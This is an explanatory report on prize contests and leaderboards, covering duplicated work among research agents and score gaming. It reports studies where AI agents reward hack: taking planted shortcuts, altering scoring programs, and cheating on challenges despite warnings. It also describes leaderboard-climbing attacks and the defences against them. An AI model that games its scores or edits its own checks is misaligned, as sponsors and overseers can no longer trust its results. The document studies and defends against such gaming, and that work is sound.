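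Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the higher quality in the open group is not a general result. They wanted large groups, so they ran each rule only once, and one brilliant early submission could account for much of the difference. The top prize in the open group was also half as large, which may explain part of the drop in participation. The reduced effort and variety fit the theory better, and the mixed group fell between the other two on both.

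The experiment also paid people whose code the winners used. Without such a payment, an entrant who publishes a good idea may lose to someone who copies it. Entrants in Parameter Golf, a contest to train very small language models, submitted many near-copies of the leading entries. On EinsteinArena, agents shared their ideas freely, but the main reward was a place in the ranking.

### Overlap among AI research agents

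In 2026 several groups looked for ways to stop AI agents researching in parallel from repeating each other's work. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) presents a team of agents with no central planner that improves machine learning programs by running experiments.

The agents record every experiment, including the failures, and each subgroup of the team keeps a list of dead ends to avoid repeating them. They also post proposals on a forum, where other agents criticize them before any agent uses computing time on them. On a task of training a small language model, this team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that Autoresearch, a single agent with the same base model, reached in 65.

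That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared record, because the team also had the criticism and specialized roles. It also counts only experiments, leaving out the additional computing the team used for its discussions. Across 24 biomedical tasks, the team averaged the 74th percentile on the leaderboards and Autoresearch averaged the 66th. The standard errors were 6 and 7 points, so this lead is at best weak evidence that the team performs better.

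*Learning to Share* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison of parallel agents with and without a shared memory. When a trained component selected what to store, the memory shortened the average task by 8.4 minutes and improved accuracy. Sharing every intermediate step also saved time but could lower accuracy, because agents picked up one another's mistakes and irrelevant notes.

A single agent can also duplicate its own work. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) studied agents that explore many branches of a problem and found that they worked out the same facts again in each branch. Some runs produced nothing, and researchers often leave these out of the averages they report. So the single system in a comparison may waste more than its published scores suggest.

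A record of finished work doesn't prevent two agents from starting the same thing at the same time. *CORAL* (2026) describes a system in which agents share a folder of notes and attempts. Each attempt has its own file, so agents never overwrite each other's files, but they can still repeat each other's ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examined a CORAL run in which four agents made 290 attempts at a programming task based on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents built the same two features, and the second version of each did not improve the best score.

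The first overlap happened because neither agent could see the other's attempt when it began its own. Before the second, one agent had written a note claiming the feature, but the other would have seen the claim only by rereading that note. CORAL also recorded both repeated attempts as improvements, since it compared each with its own starting point instead of the best result so far. A sponsor who counted improvements this way would mistake duplication for progress. These two examples come from one run, so they don't show how often such overlaps happen.

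One way to reduce duplicated effort is to record what agents plan to do as well as their results. *Agora* (2026) keeps a shared history of results, failed approaches and claims that still need checking, and lets each agent choose whether to run an experiment, propose an idea or verify earlier work. *Stateless Language Agents* goes further and has an "Advisor" assign tasks to the agents. This should prevent most overlap, but it brings back a central planner.

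All these agents work for one owner and gain nothing by hiding what they know, whereas rivals in an open competition benefit from secrecy. *MACC* (2026) argues that rewards for being first encourage human scientists to withhold results, and warns that large numbers of AI agents could waste a great deal of computing without institutions for sharing. The savings measured in cooperative teams are therefore probably close to the most that a contest could achieve. An entrant could also abuse a public list of claims by claiming every promising idea to keep rivals away, so the sponsor would have to charge for claims or let them expire quickly.

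## Entries that raise the score and miss the aim

Sharing results saves effort only if the scores measure real progress. An entrant can sometimes raise its score without helping the sponsor. Researchers call this specification gaming or, especially in AI agents, reward hacking. It includes cheating, such as using stolen test answers, but also entries that break no rule. The baker of the oversweet cake is gaming the café owner's score even if the café's rules allow any amount of sugar.

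### Why a contest makes gaming more likely

A sponsor can check only some of what it cares about, and entrants get no credit for the rest. If the café's judges never check whether a cake is still good in the evening, a baker who wants to win will spend no time making it last. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that gaming by AI agents has this kind of structural cause. That would explain why fixing one flaw so often leads agents to game something else that nobody is checking yet.

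A contest has more agents looking for flaws in the scoring than a single optimizer does, and it promotes any agent that finds one. If each entrant has an independent 2% chance of finding a flaw that beats every honest entry, the chance that an entry exploiting a flaw wins rises with the number of entrants.

| Entrants | Gamed entries, on average | Chance that a gamed entry wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
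| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |

The share of gamed entries stays at 2% as the field grows, but the winner of a large field is nearly always one of them. A flaw worth three standard deviations would usually be enough to lift an average entry to first place, since by the earlier calculation the best of 100 honest entries is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

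An agent can exploit a flaw in the scoring without anyone intending it to. If it tries hundreds of changes and keeps the ones that improve its score, it will keep a change that exploits the flaw as readily as one that improves the work.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make Cinematch, its system for predicting how customers would rate films, 10% more accurate. Netflix wanted to recommend films better. In *Big & Personal*, an account from inside the company, Amatriain explains that Netflix needed something easier to measure and chose the root-mean-square error of the predicted ratings.

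After a year of Netflix's competition, one team had improved the accuracy by 8.43% with a mixture of 107 algorithms that took more than 2,000 hours to develop. Netflix took the two best algorithms, which had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 alone and 0.88 in a simple combination. The team had built them for a fixed set of 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion and kept receiving new ones. Netflix's engineers adapted the algorithms to this larger, growing set, and both were still in use in 2013.

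The contest ended in 2009, when a merged team reached 10.06% by blending hundreds of models. It beat 40,000 other teams from 186 countries, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009). Netflix never put the winning blend into service. It tested some of the new methods, but the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. By then Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people played, searched for and browsed, so predicting star ratings mattered less.

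Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported that the algorithms Netflix was already using had improved recommendations by 6 to 7%. The teams therefore spent much of the contest on the last three or four percentage points, which Netflix hardly used. Amatriain adds that people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and that the 10% target was fairly close to this limit.

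Nobody cheated, and two useful algorithms may well have been worth $1 million to Netflix. But the score did not depend on how simple an entry was or how easy it was to run, so the winners had no reason to stop adding models. Netflix could have limited the size of an entry or the computing it needed, as later contests have done.

### A disqualified winner on Kaggle

Kaggle, a site owned by Google, hosts contests in which people build models to make predictions from data. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, sponsored one because it wanted to predict how quickly animals would find homes and use the results to improve the animals' online profiles. About 2,000 teams took part. PetFinder.my (2019) announced the winners in April of that year and said it would work with them to put their solutions to use. The first-place team scored 0.912 out of 1 and won $10,000.

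Nine months after the contest, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, was helping the site install the winning entries when he discovered that the first-placed team had obtained some of the test answers and hidden them in its code. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team used only some of these answers, to keep its score believable. Minixhofer calculated that without these answers the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th.

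Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it held mainly responsible. He lost his job at a software company, apologized and said he would return the money. He also said he had cared more about Kaggle's ranking points than about the prize, so contests that offer only prestige can also attract cheating.

Somebody found the cheat while trying to use the entry. That is a good reason to pay winners only after their entries have worked in practice. Here, a nine-month delay would have saved the prize money. But the sponsor also has to make sure that someone checks the work. Minixhofer believed he was the only volunteer who had kept helping the site. He wanted Kaggle to publish all winning code so that anyone could inspect it.

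Withholding the prize is also a weak deterrent for entrants who have nothing to lose. Suppose an entrant who would otherwise win nothing can take a $10,000 prize by cheating, and the sponsor has a 90% chance of finding out before it pays. Cheating is still worth $1,000 on average. The sponsor could require a deposit and keep it if it catches the entrant, but the deposit would have to be more than $1,111 to make cheating unprofitable. With only a 50% chance of detection, it would have to be more than the prize. The Kaggle competitor risked his career and reputation, which amounts to a large deposit. The anonymous owner of an AI agent risks neither. A cash deposit could take their place, but it would keep out honest entrants who can't afford it.

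### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026 to see how good a very small language model could be. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training had to take under ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Mintlify's *Record submissions*, a guide to the rules, gives a separate ten-minute limit for scoring.

The score was the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of web text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. Encoding a piece of text takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a probability of 1% takes about 6.6 bits. A model that gave every possible byte the same probability would score 8, and OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244.

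OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people took part in the contest and made over 2,000 submissions. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI coding agents. Runpod, the cloud company that provided the computing, says strong participants could be invited to interview at OpenAI. A $1 million computing sponsorship made the contest affordable for people without their own hardware.

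Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, divide the progress into three periods.

| Period | Best verified score at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 23 March | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| 23 March to 22 April | 1.064 | 0.06 |
| 23 to 30 April | 1.058 | 0.006 |

The total improvement was 13.6%, and hardly any single technique contributed more than 1%. One early exception gave the model more of the preceding text when predicting each word, without changing the model itself. This lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the total improvement, but scoring required 16 times as much computing. The rules encouraged entrants to experiment with scoring methods, so the change was legitimate, and it arguably gives a fairer picture of what the model can do. But someone who wants a small model that uses little computing on a phone would not gain much from it.

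OpenAI found the many near-copies of leading entries useful because they spread and refined good ideas, although they also created a lot of noise. But when an entry that broke the guidelines got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes built on its approach.

*Parameter Golf*, a participant's history of the contest by leon2k2k2k, describes several such episodes. Someone would report a score below 1.0, others would build on the method, and a long public argument about whether it was valid would follow. The contest started with incomplete rules, so participants worked out four further conditions for a valid score while it was running. In *Return to the Competition*, anthonymaio announced first place with a score of 0.8637 after changing three settings and put the cost of two submissions at $55, but the best verified score in the contest never fell below 1.05.

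Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected test data had leaked into them. OpenAI had verified only 61 of the remaining 1,430. Among the competitive entries, the only technique that clearly helped was combining the model with simple statistics about which words or characters follow one another. But leon2k2k2k argues that the largest gains from one such method came from a mathematical mistake and disappeared when people corrected it. If so, invalid entries may have distorted what researchers learned from the contest, even though none of them won.

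Near the end of the competition, several entries beat the record by an implausible margin, with scores as low as 1.043. Many participants had copied the same data preparation script, and an error in it had put 80% of the test documents into the training data. Most of them didn't know. One participant had found and fixed the error eight days earlier, but it was accidentally reintroduced the same day. That participant also submitted the entry that scored 1.043. After the organizers removed the affected entries, a valid one won with 1.0565.

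Letting entrants see each other's work can reduce duplicated effort, but in Parameter Golf it also spread invalid methods and a damaging mistake. A sponsor that publishes entries may therefore have to hide invalid ones as soon as it finds them.

### Reproducing entries and rewarding people who flag them

OpenAI reran every entry on its main leaderboard before accepting it as a record. Rerunning an entry catches invented scores and results that can't be repeated, but not a flaw in the data or the calculation, because the same flaw produces the same score every time. The entries with leaked test documents could have passed this check.

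Someone therefore has to read the code, but OpenAI couldn't read every entry when it was receiving hundreds a day. It built a bot on Codex, its coding agent, to check new submissions and flag suspicious ones for people to review. OpenAI doesn't report how many invalid entries the bot missed or how many valid ones it flagged.

Participants did some of the checking themselves. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* explains that anyone could publicly challenge an entry on its submission page. Some people also built tools to help others check their own entries against the rules. This scrutiny helped expose the leaked documents in time for a valid entry to win.

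A sponsor could also pay for successful challenges to entries, as the Deep Funding market does in effect. Suppose checking an entry costs $20 and reliably reveals any gaming. If 2% of entries are invalid, a reviewer who checks entries at random will spend an average of $1,000 per invalid entry found, so the reward has to be at least that much. But gamed entries are concentrated at the top of the ranking. If half of the top ten entries are invalid, checking those ten costs $40 per invalid entry found, so a much smaller reward is enough.

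Rivals near the top already have a reason to check the leader for cheating, since they move up if it loses its place. The reward for exposing cheating matters more for everyone else, and for cheats that take weeks to find. The sponsor would also need to charge for false accusations, or entrants could flag every rival and leave the organizers to investigate.

### How often agents take a planted shortcut

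Parameter Golf can't show how often agents game a score, because nobody checked all the entries the same way. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three small prediction tasks. Each contained an optional shortcut that improved the score on public test data but didn't work on hidden data. Two also had a real pattern for an honest agent to find. In the third, the answers were random, so no honest method could do better than 50% on new data.

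Seven agents did 180 runs each, half of them with a warning against such shortcuts. Two AI judges then examined each run, including the final program and its performance on the hidden data. On average, they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking.

| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
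| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the average by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that came from GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 looks much more honest than the others mainly because it often did very little. It recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%.

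The judges were told to count an entry as reward hacking if it had learned to exploit the public data through ordinary optimization, even without any sign of intent, so these figures don't measure deliberate cheating. However, the agents usually knew about the problem. Six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of their runs that both judges labeled reward hacking.

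The agents differed in how they judged the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it as successful in 43.2% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 34.7%. The agents' instructions described the goal as simply getting the best score, so many of them may have regarded the shortcut as a good solution. A sponsor gets a useless winner whether or not the agent sees a problem with the shortcut.

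Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3% involved reward hacking with this request and 55.6% without it.

Stricter warnings worked better in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating moved to a different method. The contrast with BAITBENCH may come from the tasks. A prompt can easily forbid looking up a published solution because it is a separate act, whereas the BAITBENCH shortcuts resemble normal data analysis.

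Cheating also raised scores substantially. Without any warning, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates, so a contest that counted passes could easily have picked the wrong winner.

### Why another benchmark found much lower rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, investigating computer logs and speeding up programs. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Differences between models can't explain the gap between the two benchmarks, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on this one and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 76.1% on BAITBENCH. The tests also differ in several ways.

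| | BAITBENCH | Reward Hacking Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The best possible score in the time available | A correct result, which passes or fails |
| Opportunities | The researchers planted a shortcut in every task | Weaknesses typical of ordinary test environments |
| What counts | A final entry that relies on the shortcut or fails on hidden data | A logged action that exploits the test, even if the result is correct |

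The goal probably explains an important part of the difference. An agent that has honestly passed a test has nothing more to gain from a shortcut, and the models in Thaman's benchmark succeeded on 76% to 89% of the tasks. In BAITBENCH, an agent with a good honest solution could still improve its score by taking the shortcut. The same is true in a contest, where an entrant always gains by beating the current leader. BAITBENCH's higher rates are therefore the better guide to how agents might behave in a contest with an obvious flaw, although most sponsors don't plant flaws on purpose.

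Training seems to explain much of the variation within Thaman's benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but the developers trained V3 further mostly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. V3's rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. OpenAI's models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while o3, trained heavily by reinforcement learning, had a rate of 11.8%. The models' training also differed in other ways, so this is strong evidence of a link but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is the cause.

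Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, in which an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12, without adding new ways to cheat. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. For the Claude models alone, the increase could be chance. Still, a model that behaves well on easy tests may cheat in a contest, where the problems are usually hard and many entrants have no realistic chance of winning honestly.

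### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Thaman also made the test environment more secure, with measures such as protecting the scoring files and checking each step separately. Reward hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). This is a much better result than warnings produced in BAITBENCH, and the measures don't depend on the agents' cooperation.

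A sponsor has to block every way of cheating, however. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested defences against two kinds of cheating: changing the scoring program and reading the test data during training. A scripted attacker succeeded every time against either defence alone and never against both together. Ordinary agents, given no instructions to cheat, tried to change the scoring program in half of the runs. Locking the program stopped all of these attempts from affecting the score, but made the median run take 25 to 31% longer.

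The figure of one half needs some caution because Atinafu and Cohen counted any change to the scoring program as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. They also used two small models, and two types of agent in equal numbers, so a rate of exactly 50% with both models could mean that one type always changed the program and the other never did.

Sponsors often leave such gaps open. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two language models, found that all four of its agent benchmarks could be gamed to some degree. It also cites evidence of gaming in public leaderboard results. The developers repaired the test environments and offered their fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers so that others wouldn't have to find the same flaws.

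Isolation protects the scoring process but can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. A perfectly secure scorer would still have rewarded Netflix's unwieldy blend and the shortcuts that agents in BAITBENCH could find in the data they were supposed to study. Those shortcuts could be detected only on hidden data. On the two tasks with a real pattern, the median gap between the public and hidden errors was 1.005 for reward-hacking runs and 0.012 for the others. Ranking entries on the hidden data would have removed the shortcut's advantage. But hidden checks may also tempt some agents to cheat in other ways, since cheating rates in Thaman's benchmark rose sharply at the first step whose result the agents couldn't verify themselves.

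## Winners whose scores are partly luck

Even when a sponsor ranks entries on hidden data, the winning score will usually be too high. Suppose the café owner's judges would mark the same cake slightly differently on another day. If 100 bakers enter, the cake with the highest mark is probably a good cake that also got a higher mark than the judges would usually give it. This is the winner's curse, and it occurs even if every baker enters once and learns nothing from the marks.

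A second problem arises if bakers can enter a new cake every day and see its mark. They may discover that one judge loves cinnamon and raise their marks without baking cakes the regulars like better. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. A hidden test prevents it by giving entrants no feedback, but the winning score is still the highest of many noisy scores.

### How much of the lead is luck

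Suppose 100 entrants all have a true quality of 70 points, and each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. By the earlier best-of-many calculation, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore

70 + 2.51 × 2 = 75.0

The winner is no better than anyone else, so the extra 5 points are all luck. If the sponsor had promised a bonus for any score of at least 75, it would pay the bonus 46% of the time for an entry worth 70.

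Now suppose that true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation of 2 points. The variances add up, so scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83, and the winner's expected lead over the average score is 2.51 × 2.83 = 7.1 points. With normal distributions, the part of a lead that reflects quality is on average

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_e that of the noise. The sponsor picks the winner by score alone, so this fraction applies to the winner as well. Here it is one half, so about 3.5 points of the lead are real and 3.5 are luck.

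| Noise (standard deviation) | Winner's lead in score | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The best of the 100 entries is on average 5.0 points better than the mean, but noise lets weaker entries win, so it also lowers the quality of the entry the sponsor gets. The winning score is highest in the noisiest contest, even though the winner's true quality is lowest there.

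Luck affects scores less when the test is larger. An entry that answers 80% of questions correctly has a standard error of 2 points on a test of 400 questions and 0.4 points on one of 10,000. Luck also matters somewhat less when all entries answer the same questions, since an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. The sponsor can find out how good the winner really is by scoring it once more on fresh data.

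### When the same agent runs again

AI agents add another source of luck, because the same agent can produce a better or worse entry each time it runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They paired three agents with two language models and ran each pairing 52 times. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. A hidden test of a million flights made the scoring very precise, so nearly all the variation in scores came from the runs.

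After the researchers excluded runs that broke the data rules, a typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the pairings apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

A sponsor who wants the finished program, however, benefits from a good run whether it came from luck or skill. When the best of three attempts was chosen using other data, it still beat a single attempt by 0.0081 on the hidden test. A contest can therefore be a good way to get a program even if it is a poor way to decide which agent to hire.

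The hidden test did not show how well the programs would work on later flights, because its flights came from 2006, the same year as those the agents had used for tuning. On flights from 2007, the programs' improvement over the starting code was only a third as large. A sponsor who plans to use the winner next year should hold back its most recent data for the final test.

### How scores reveal the answers

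Kaggle guards against adaptive overfitting by splitting each contest's test data at random. One part is used for the public score shown during the contest, and the other for the private score that determines the winner. Entrants submit answers for both parts without knowing which is which. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) points out that someone could lead the public ranking for a month and, in theory, finish last.

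*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant can climb a public ranking without knowing anything about the subject, for example when every question has a yes or no answer.

1. The entrant submits many sets of random answers.
2. It keeps the sets that scored above 50%.
3. For each question, it submits the majority answer among the sets it kept.

Each of these sets is right slightly more than half the time on the public questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 public questions and 1,000 random sets, the final submission gets about 61% of the public questions right but still only 50% of the private ones. An honest entrant who tries many small changes and keeps whatever raises the public score does a milder version of this.

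Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 1 point and the entrant's best score is 80. If the next submission scores 80.6, the leaderboard still shows 80, and the entrant doesn't learn whether the change helped or hurt. If a later submission scores 81.3, the leaderboard shows 81, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

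With this margin, the best score can rise only about 100 times between 0 and 100, however often the entrant submits, so nearly all the feedback is "no improvement". Relatively few histories of feedback are therefore possible, and they can lead to relatively few different submissions. A large enough test set will measure all of these submissions accurately.

For k submissions and n test questions, Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin the published best score is, with high probability, within an error of order

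(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true quality of the best submission so far. This holds for any strategy, including a deliberate attack. When the board shows every score exactly, the random-answer attack can produce an error of order √(k/n). With 4,000 questions, going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but the Ladder's bound by only 1.09.

However, the board hides small but real improvements. In a contest where progress comes in many small steps, such as Parameter Golf, a wide margin would hide most of it. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a version that sets its own margin, based on how much two submissions' errors differ from question to question. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the top ten barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the test mainly shows that the method does no harm.

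The guarantee also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if an entrant created 100 fake accounts, the sponsor would need about 100 times as much data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) adds that publishing even the best score alone reveals too much, and proposes publishing an estimate from a random resample of the test data instead.

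### Little overfitting on Kaggle

In practice, adaptive overfitting has been much rarer than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average public and private scores were within 2 points, and the differences went in both directions, as expected from chance. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest of these contests, the gap was at most about 1 point.

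Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organizers hadn't divided the data randomly. The others had very small test sets, or sets that were smaller than they looked. One test set had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Their result therefore applies to popular classification contests with large, randomly divided test sets and entrants who were mostly trying to solve the problem. Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes contests more reliable. But Kaggle already limited how often people could submit, so these contests are weak evidence about an AI agent that could submit thousands of times a day. One explanation for the good results, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who pay attention only to clear improvements are in effect following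 the Ladder on their own.

Even a small amount of overfitting can change who wins. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, the leader of the public ranking fell to eighth place on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), that team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. When researchers reanalysed the final scores by resampling the data, they found that the winner's lead held up, but the order of second and third place was uncertain.

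### AI agents in machine-learning contests

The evidence is similar for AI agents, at least when they can't see the test answers. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks. The agents tried up to several hundred changes per task and saw a validation score after each one. The scores on hidden data rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

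The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit, so the agent learned only whether its latest model was the best so far. This is an even stricter version of the Ladder. The agents did as well as before or slightly better on all eight tasks. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible histories at the last improvement, few enough for a useful guarantee. On the five classification tasks, the guaranteed margin of error was 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and hidden scores were at most 1.9 points. A sponsor of a similar contest could probably hide the exact scores with little loss in performance.

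The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the overfitting came from the instruction alone. The instruction's separate effect matters for contests because entrants badly want to win but usually can't see the answers.

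Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect this overfitting. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the entry in at most 128 tokens, and had it rebuild the entry without the validation data. The rebuilt version fell clearly short for all 38 overfitted checkpoints and for only six of the other 64. A sponsor could try this test on its finalists, but the test might wrongly reject honest entries that are hard to describe briefly, such as the winning blend in the Netflix Prize.

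Some apparent overfitting by agents is noise. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on past Kaggle contests and compares them with the private rankings. Research with this benchmark found that the share of runs in which agents win medals would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points if they chose their final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. Part of that gap is a winner's curse, since choosing by test score also selects submissions that were lucky on the test.

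Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tried to remove the noise. They divided the data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% only to choose the final submission. A separate program calculated the scores, so agents couldn't report mistaken ones. Earlier agents had often stopped improving or got worse within a day. Their agent beat an average of 81.5% of human entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. They conclude that bugs and lucky data splits, rather than memorized validation data, had caused most of the earlier decline.

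Changing the test data can still change the results a lot. *KompeteAI* (2025) reports that an agent called MLE-STAR won medals in 20% of a set of contests when scored by MLE-bench, but in only 13% when the researchers submitted its work to Kaggle. It won medals under both in 7% of the contests.

### Private tests on a chatbot ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

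From its simulations, the paper estimates the advantage at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In a small test on the site, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. A company that can publish the higher rating benefits from this luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though one may really have been better.

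In its reply, Arena said that the simulation had nothing to do with its real votes. Its separate *Feedback on Figure 7* explains that the simulation mixed choosing a version that is actually better with choosing one that was lucky. Arena estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. The estimate is plausible, since a rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would therefore be rated about 14 points too high.

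Arena has the better argument about luck, but new votes can't correct for adaptation to its visitors. If a company tests 27 versions and picks the one that Arena's visitors like best, more votes from the same visitors will confirm the choice. Private tests also give companies more of the visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to Arena's ranking.

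The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, while Singh and colleagues saw no academic lab doing so. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main point, that companies could quietly withdraw their weaker versions.

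Arena, then called LMArena, changed its rules in 2025. Its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions at once. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The policy also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the ranking. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site replaced this label with a "preliminary" one, which applied to every model tested anonymously until that model had enough new votes.

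Arena's April 2026 rules keep this label, but developers can still test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and strictly limit the number of versions tested at a time, for example to three. The changes therefore deal with luck but do little about adaptation.

### Small jury samples in Deep Funding

Deep Funding had much less data than most Kaggle contests. Gasquez examined the 407 jury comparisons available to entrants in the first contest and found that 252 of the 321 different pairs had been judged by only one juror each. Removing one juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the projects' weights by an average of 34%, while removing any other juror changed them by less than 6%.

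The public ranking was a poor guide to the final one. One entrant, kwachunling, reached the top ten on the public ranking with a neural network, earned no points on the final one, and concluded that the model had overfitted. A team from Bhutan joined about five hours before the deadline, after the organizers had added the public test data to the training data. The team fitted a simple model to all the data and went straight to first place on the public ranking, knowing that its score was inflated.

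The problem was worse in one part of GG24, where entrants had to divide the credit for 83 projects among their dependencies. The public score covered only three of the projects, and the organizers released the jury's answers for those three about a week before the end. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, i-anasop reports copying the released answers and reaching an error of almost zero. Changing the weights for the other 80 projects did not affect the public score.

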